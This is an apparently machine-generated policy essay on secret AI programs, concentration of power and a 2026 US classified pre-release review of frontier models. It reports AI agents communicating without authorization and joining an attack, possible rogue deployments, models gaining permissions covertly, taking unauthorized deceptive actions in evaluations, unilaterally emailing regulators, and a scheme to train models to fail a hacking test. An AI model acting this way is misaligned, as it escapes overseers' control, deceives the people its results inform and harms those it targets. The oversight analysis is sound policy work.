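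In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

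AI therefore seems better at pursuing a measurable goal than at finding a promising new idea. If this difference persists, a secret program will remove programmers and testers from its access list first and the people who choose the direction of research last. Those who choose the direction are likely to be close to the program's leaders.

Secrecy could also increase without anyone losing a job. An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* said that colleagues used to ask one another for small favors, such as help with a script, and that each favor created "a little mutual awareness", but that they now ask Claude instead. Engineers who stop asking each other questions may know less about what the rest of the company is doing.

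### AI systems that refuse or report

An AI workforce might not be as obedient as the argument assumes. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and if a model refused to help with an illegal program, thousands of copies would refuse at once. Some models have gone further in tests. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing and had been told to take initiative.

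However, developers decide how models behave and can train a version without these limits. Forethought notes that AI companies already give employees such "helpful-only" models for research. A senior executive could demand one, perhaps saying that refusals waste time. Forethought therefore suggests that companies avoid making these models, or let people use them only through systems that record each use or require several people's permission.

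It also proposes "AI whistleblowing", in which a model alerts independent people if someone asks it to help with a coup. This would restore part of the check that a program loses when it replaces human staff, but an AI agent that sees only one small task may misunderstand it, as a worker in a compartment might. Suppose 50,000 agents each do ten tasks a day and wrongly report one task in 100,000. Investigators would get five false alarms a day and might soon stop taking them seriously.

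Records may be a more dependable check. People can plan something without writing it down, but the computers that run AI agents can save everything the agents read and write. Stix and colleagues think that replacing human intermediaries with AI would leave less of a paper trail, which seems right only if nobody keeps the logs or if the people under suspicion control them. The CIA, for example, destroyed videotapes of its own interrogations.

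The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that investigators can use records to reconstruct in detail what AI agents did, but sometimes only after an attack. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Investigators could rarely be so precise about a human conspiracy.

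### Leaders who do not understand their own program

The Hugging Face case also suggests that leaders may lose control of a program run by AI, even if few people have access to it. OpenAI's executives had authority over those agents, but 1,200 of the agents were communicating in a way the company had not authorized.

When the leaders replace 700 researchers with AI, they also lose people who could have told them what was going wrong, so they may end up like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Another Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". METR studied internal models and concluded that some agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

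Stix and colleagues treat this as a separate danger. An AI system could gradually gain computing power and permissions while appearing to do its job, and people would have less time to check each generation of models before the next one arrived. Replacing staff with AI could therefore make a few leaders very powerful, or it could leave them wrongly believing they are in charge.

This should make self-interested leaders cautious about dismissing the people who understand the system. But it may not stop them if a rival is close behind, because they could lose their lead while people check the AI's work.

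### Rivals that catch up

Competition could also limit what a secret program achieves, because a company that hid a powerful model might soon face rivals with similar ones. An Anthropic employee later said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That head start did not give Anthropic control of the market.

Forethought replies that a few months could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. If a company makes a year's progress in six months, as in Stix and colleagues' example, a six-month lead is worth as much as a one-year lead is now. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers both the possibility that competitors may soon catch up and the possibility that the first project to build AGI (AI with broad human-level ability or better) may become a kind of world government.

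Whether a secret program could gain a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic estimated in August that development was moving at less than double its normal speed, which makes such a lead look unlikely for now but is weaker evidence about 2027.

Competition also does little to widen control inside each company. Five rival companies could each have a secret project known to 50 people.

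### One government project or several companies

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for moving this work into a secret government project. He predicted that the United States would have one by 2027 or 2028, and wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence". He expected the important decisions to be made in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information.

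Aschenbrenner's main reason was security. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and thought American companies were protecting their research poorly. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He also argued that a government with an established chain of command and constitutional checks should control superintelligence, rather than a company's chief executive.

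He has a point about authority, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But the checks he relied on work only if the people responsible for them know what is happening. If the government made the project a waived special access program, only 8 to 12 legislators would be entitled to know the details. The project's cost might force the government to tell more legislators, although the War Department hid most of the cost of the atomic bomb.

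Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that, as of May 2026, most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology had come true or were on track, but most of his political proposals had not happened. AI companies had not merged their efforts, and the government had not used its emergency production powers to start the project. Some of his deadlines are still in the future.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, compares a single project with several. They find it very unclear which is better, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to recognize misconduct and a reason to expose it. A single project would have no such rivals in the West, would face less pressure to offer its AI to others, and would probably be closer to the government.

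They also take the case for a single project seriously. Western companies would no longer be racing each other, and thieves would have fewer places to attack. But a single project might attract more determined spies and prompt China to speed up its own work. The government could instead require several companies to meet high security standards.

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, and expects a single project to be more careful, could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Hadshar and Davidson also admit that securing several companies might turn out to be impossible.

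They argue that rising costs won't necessarily leave only one project. For example, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Forethought has also studied a joint project run by several governments, but most of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is unfinished.

### Sharing access and checking the models

Forethought suggests ways to limit a leading project's advantage without making it publish everything. The government could require the project to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also require the project to sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best (a measure that accounts for better methods). The leader would keep a smaller lead. Selling weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from,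 so it conflicts with RAND's advice more than selling access does.

Stix and colleagues want companies to test models for hidden goals before using them internally, and to tell cleared staff and government agencies what the models can do. They propose a board to oversee internal deployment and a separate team to monitor it. They also recommend giving employees access to advanced models only if they need it, and perhaps only if they have a security clearance. This would reduce misuse, but it is another need-to-know rule, and they acknowledge that restricting access to a few teams can weaken oversight.

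To find secret loyalties, Forethought recommends audits by people who can examine a model's internals, its training data and the code used to train it. If a company won't let outsiders see all of this, an internal team could have full access and outside auditors a more limited version. Other proposals make tampering harder:

- Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work.
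- Several people would review all the code used to build a model.
- The company would compute a digital fingerprint from the finished weights and store it in several places. A later check would show whether anyone had changed them.

These measures are designed to keep people in the program whom automation might otherwise remove. They take time and money, so leaders have an ordinary commercial reason to drop them and may also have a sinister one.

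A leader who wants to seize power could try to remove all limits on AI use. Forethought accepts this but thinks the limits would still help. A government that buys AI can't change the terms of service by itself, and other powerful people could resist losing their access to information. Many leaders might also plan to seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. Each leader has some reason to support limits now, before anyone knows who will be able to seize power.

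Employees are in a good position to demand these safeguards while companies still need their work. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

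Anthropic has said it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents. If Anthropic keeps the right to remove most of their evidence before publication, the public would learn little more than it did from METR, but a few more people would know enough to object.

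Letting more people into a secret program need not make a leak much more likely. The leaders of the hypothetical 50-person project could admit 20 more employees, five outside evaluators and eight legislators, for a total of 83 people. By Grimes's highest estimate of how often people leak, the chance of exposure over ten years would rise from about 12 percent to 18 percent, and by his lowest it would stay below 1 percent.

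## The US government's classified review of frontier AI, 2026

In June 2026, the US government began setting up a system to review AI companies' most capable models before release, instead of the single secret project that Aschenbrenner expected. The government has shown most of the rules to only a few companies. The public part is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2.

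### How the review works

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to design the review. They had to consult White House advisers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes technical standards. For a company that takes part, the steps are roughly these:

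1. The company asks the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model, meaning one whose hacking ability is above a classified threshold.
2. Officials measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified test.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.
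4. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The company and the government choose those partners together. They get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the trusted partners, so the government may see the model well over a month before the public does. News reports often count the 30 days back from public release instead.

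It is less clear who sets the threshold. The agencies must "determine the threshold", but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. IAPS, an AI policy institute, reads this to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides which models are above it. Others think the director does both.

Section 3 also rules out using it to create a mandatory license for releasing AI models. A company may therefore decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline.

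Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to help secure data centers. The NSA therefore both judges how dangerous a model is and belongs to the group of agencies that want to use it.

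### The framework the order did not classify

The order classifies the test and its results but not the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies take part. Many people outside the government expected to read the framework.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic edited a draft of the framework in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official told reporters that things being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller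 AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

- The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models.
- During the government's 30 days, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.
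- Officials from several offices carry out the review.

These accounts are secondhand, and the framework's text may be more precise than their descriptions of it. If the accounts are right, the framework restricts internal deployment only briefly. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then, a company's staff and AI agents may have been using a model for months.

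### Who has seen what

The table combines the order, press reports and court filings. Officials may have briefed some legislators privately.

| Group | Test and threshold | Framework | Names of trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies running the review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies at the August meeting | Only what officials choose to share | Yes, at least in a briefing | Probably those approved for their own models |
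| Other developers | No | No | No |
| Congress | No sign of it | Apparently not, as of September 1 | No sign of it |
| Public | No | Only press reports | No |

The companies under review therefore seem to know more about the rules than the legislators who could change them. Three of the companies also helped edit the rules.

Semafor pointed out that developers who were not at the meeting have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Nolan reports that smaller companies and those with open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. But open models are also left out of the review, which could help their developers catch up. It is also unclear whether any foreign government, even an ally, can be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

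### The testing center that stopped publishing

In June the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small division of the Commerce Department, to stop publishing the results of its tests of what leading models could do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this to a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources.

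*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the center had stopped publishing by November. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that White House officials could change or tone down the center's findings. Others hope the connection will bring more attention and money to the center, whose budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

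The end of these reports may matter more to outsiders than the secrecy of the new test, because the reports gave legislators and researchers something to compare with the companies' own claims.

A government can publish a test's findings without publishing the test, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done with its hacking exercises. According to Nolan, the institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking evaluations in July, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

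### Requests from Congress

On August 4, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its standards for judging a model's risk, which Senator Warner's office (2026) called "opaque". According to MeriTalk, they warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones depended on a "black-box" process.

One of the five was Mark Warner, a member of the Gang of Eight, but that group's rules don't entitle him to hear about a review of commercial software. His signature suggests that even a legislator with unusual access to secrets lacked the answers he wanted.

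That month members of Congress also began asking why the testing center had stopped publishing. Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place that oversight in one.

In September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all 100 senators on how the administration tests models, limits technology exports to China and prepares for AI-assisted hacking. His statement gave no date and did not name the officials who would attend, according to the news report *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). The briefing would still exclude the public, but senators could discuss it with one another, which members of the Gang of Eight often cannot do with their own briefings.

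The White House faced pressure from both left and right. A coalition of more than two dozen organizations from both sides asked it to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Later in September, Todd Young, a Republican senator, pressed for more oversight (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). The framework was still unpublished on October 6, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

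Congress does have some leverage. The order also created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, through which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws. *Complaint* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, explains that GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on a 2015 law that shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That protection expires unless Congress renews it, and a senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

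When the group filed its complaint on September 1, the protection was due to end on September 30, and the Senate had voted to extend it to December 11. Like the House in 1944, Congress had to vote on support for a program whose terms it had not seen, but this time its members knew that the terms were being withheld. They could refuse to renew the protection until they saw the terms, but companies might then share fewer warnings about real attacks.

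The November elections may give critics of the framework stronger tools. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote in a letter released by his office (2026) that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. The majority party controls the Senate's committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. He proposed a select committee on AI. The new committee would have to fight for each document unless Congress also gave it a legal right to information, as it did for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

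Other proposals would use legislation to inform more people about frontier AI. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes one bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require independent audits of frontier models. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious AI incident.

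### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for records showing the framework's text, the terms for companies, the names of participants and the government's legal authority for the program. It did not ask for the classified test or threshold.

The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. Protect Democracy sued on September 1, arguing that new models were coming out so fast that the information would soon be useless. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to release all records they could not lawfully withhold by September 30.

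In September the two sides reached an agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list of 30 records, which total 60 pages:

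- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May 24, which the government cites as its record of the program's legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, totaling 46 pages, about trusted partners approved to use a covered model before its release.

The government withheld the framework partly under the act's national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. Yet in August the White House official had talked about the framework as if it were unclassified. Perhaps the official was speaking imprecisely, or part of the document was classified all along.

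Officials may also have classified it later. Obama's 2009 order lets an agency classify a document after someone has asked for it, if a senior official directs or takes part in the decision. The October letter does not make clear whether this happened. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which does not match the definition of any of the three classification levels.

The government also said it could not release even part of any record. It is hard to believe that all of the framework had to be withheld, since officials had gone over it with a group of competing companies and people briefed on it had described it to reporters. But a judge who read it might still find that most paragraphs refer to something secret.

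The government said it had drawn the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. If the lists came from the AI companies, as seems likely, early access may go mainly to their existing customers. That would disadvantage the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, because they may have no contract with an AI company.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these refusals as of November 6.

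### What needs to be secret

There is a good case for classifying the test. A realistic hacking test might include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing the test would reveal them to attackers. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators noted that even when a fix exists, organizations can take weeks or months to test and install it. A published test would also show foreign governments which attacks American agencies know how to look for.

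Developers could also train their models to fail parts of the test. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 60. A company whose model solves 65 could train it to fail six of those. The model would then score 59 and avoid the designation, although it would be nearly as good at hacking as before.

These arguments are weaker for the other parts of the program:

| What the government withholds | Likely harm from publishing it |
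|---|---|
| Test tasks | High: attackers could learn from them and developers could train to them |
| Threshold | Moderate: developers could aim just below it |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate: hackers would know whom to attack to reach the model |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Low |
| Framework's procedures | Low, apart from security details |
| Legal authority | Very low |

Keeping the threshold secret also means that a developer may not know whether to expect a review. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the test classified but publishing a rough screen based on computing power or general ability. American export rules for chips already use public measures such as processor speed. A company could try to stay below the public screen, but the government could revise it as models changed.

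### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. If the test missed an important kind of attack, the director might approve a dangerous model, and the company that built it would have little reason to complain.

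The federation proposes two changes:

1. The Defense Department would appoint independent research centers to assess the models. They include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which already have secure buildings and do classified work for the government.
2. NIST would consult the security agencies and publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organization does.

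Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money.

Both changes are compatible with a classified test. The assessors would know enough to challenge the NSA's director, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to tell an important customer that it is wrong. The assessors would be a stronger check if they also had to report disagreements to Congress.

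Publishing the criteria for partners would be simpler. A hospital or a small bank that was left out could then see why and apply again.

### Whose control becomes narrower

In some ways the review increases the number of people who control a frontier model. Without it, a company can choose a model's first customers largely on its own, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. The review lets a few officials examine such a model before its release and help decide who gets it.

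Hierarchy explains why one official makes the decision; the head of a civilian agency might also decide alone under an open process. But Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that when the government reviews drugs, vehicles or environmental permits, it publishes some of its criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. Secrecy prevents other developers, Congress and the public from using such criteria and records to challenge a decision.

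The framework is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, because the public knows it exists but not what it contains. Senators could therefore write letters about it and a nonprofit could sue, but by early November three months of such pressure had not made the text public.

It is harder to judge how much control the companies lose. Formally they lose little, because they can refuse to take part and release a model anyway. But on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to send Anthropic a directive. Within 90 minutes the public had lost access worldwide to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy, which says the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. The government first let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

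Section 3's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to that section, so it would not stop the Commerce Department from doing this again. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That may be too strong, because there is no public evidence that the government has punished a company for declining a review. But a company considering declining has to take into account what happened to Anthropic. It also has to guess at the government's legal powers, unless officials have explained them privately, because the record the government cites on those powers is one of the 30 it has withheld.
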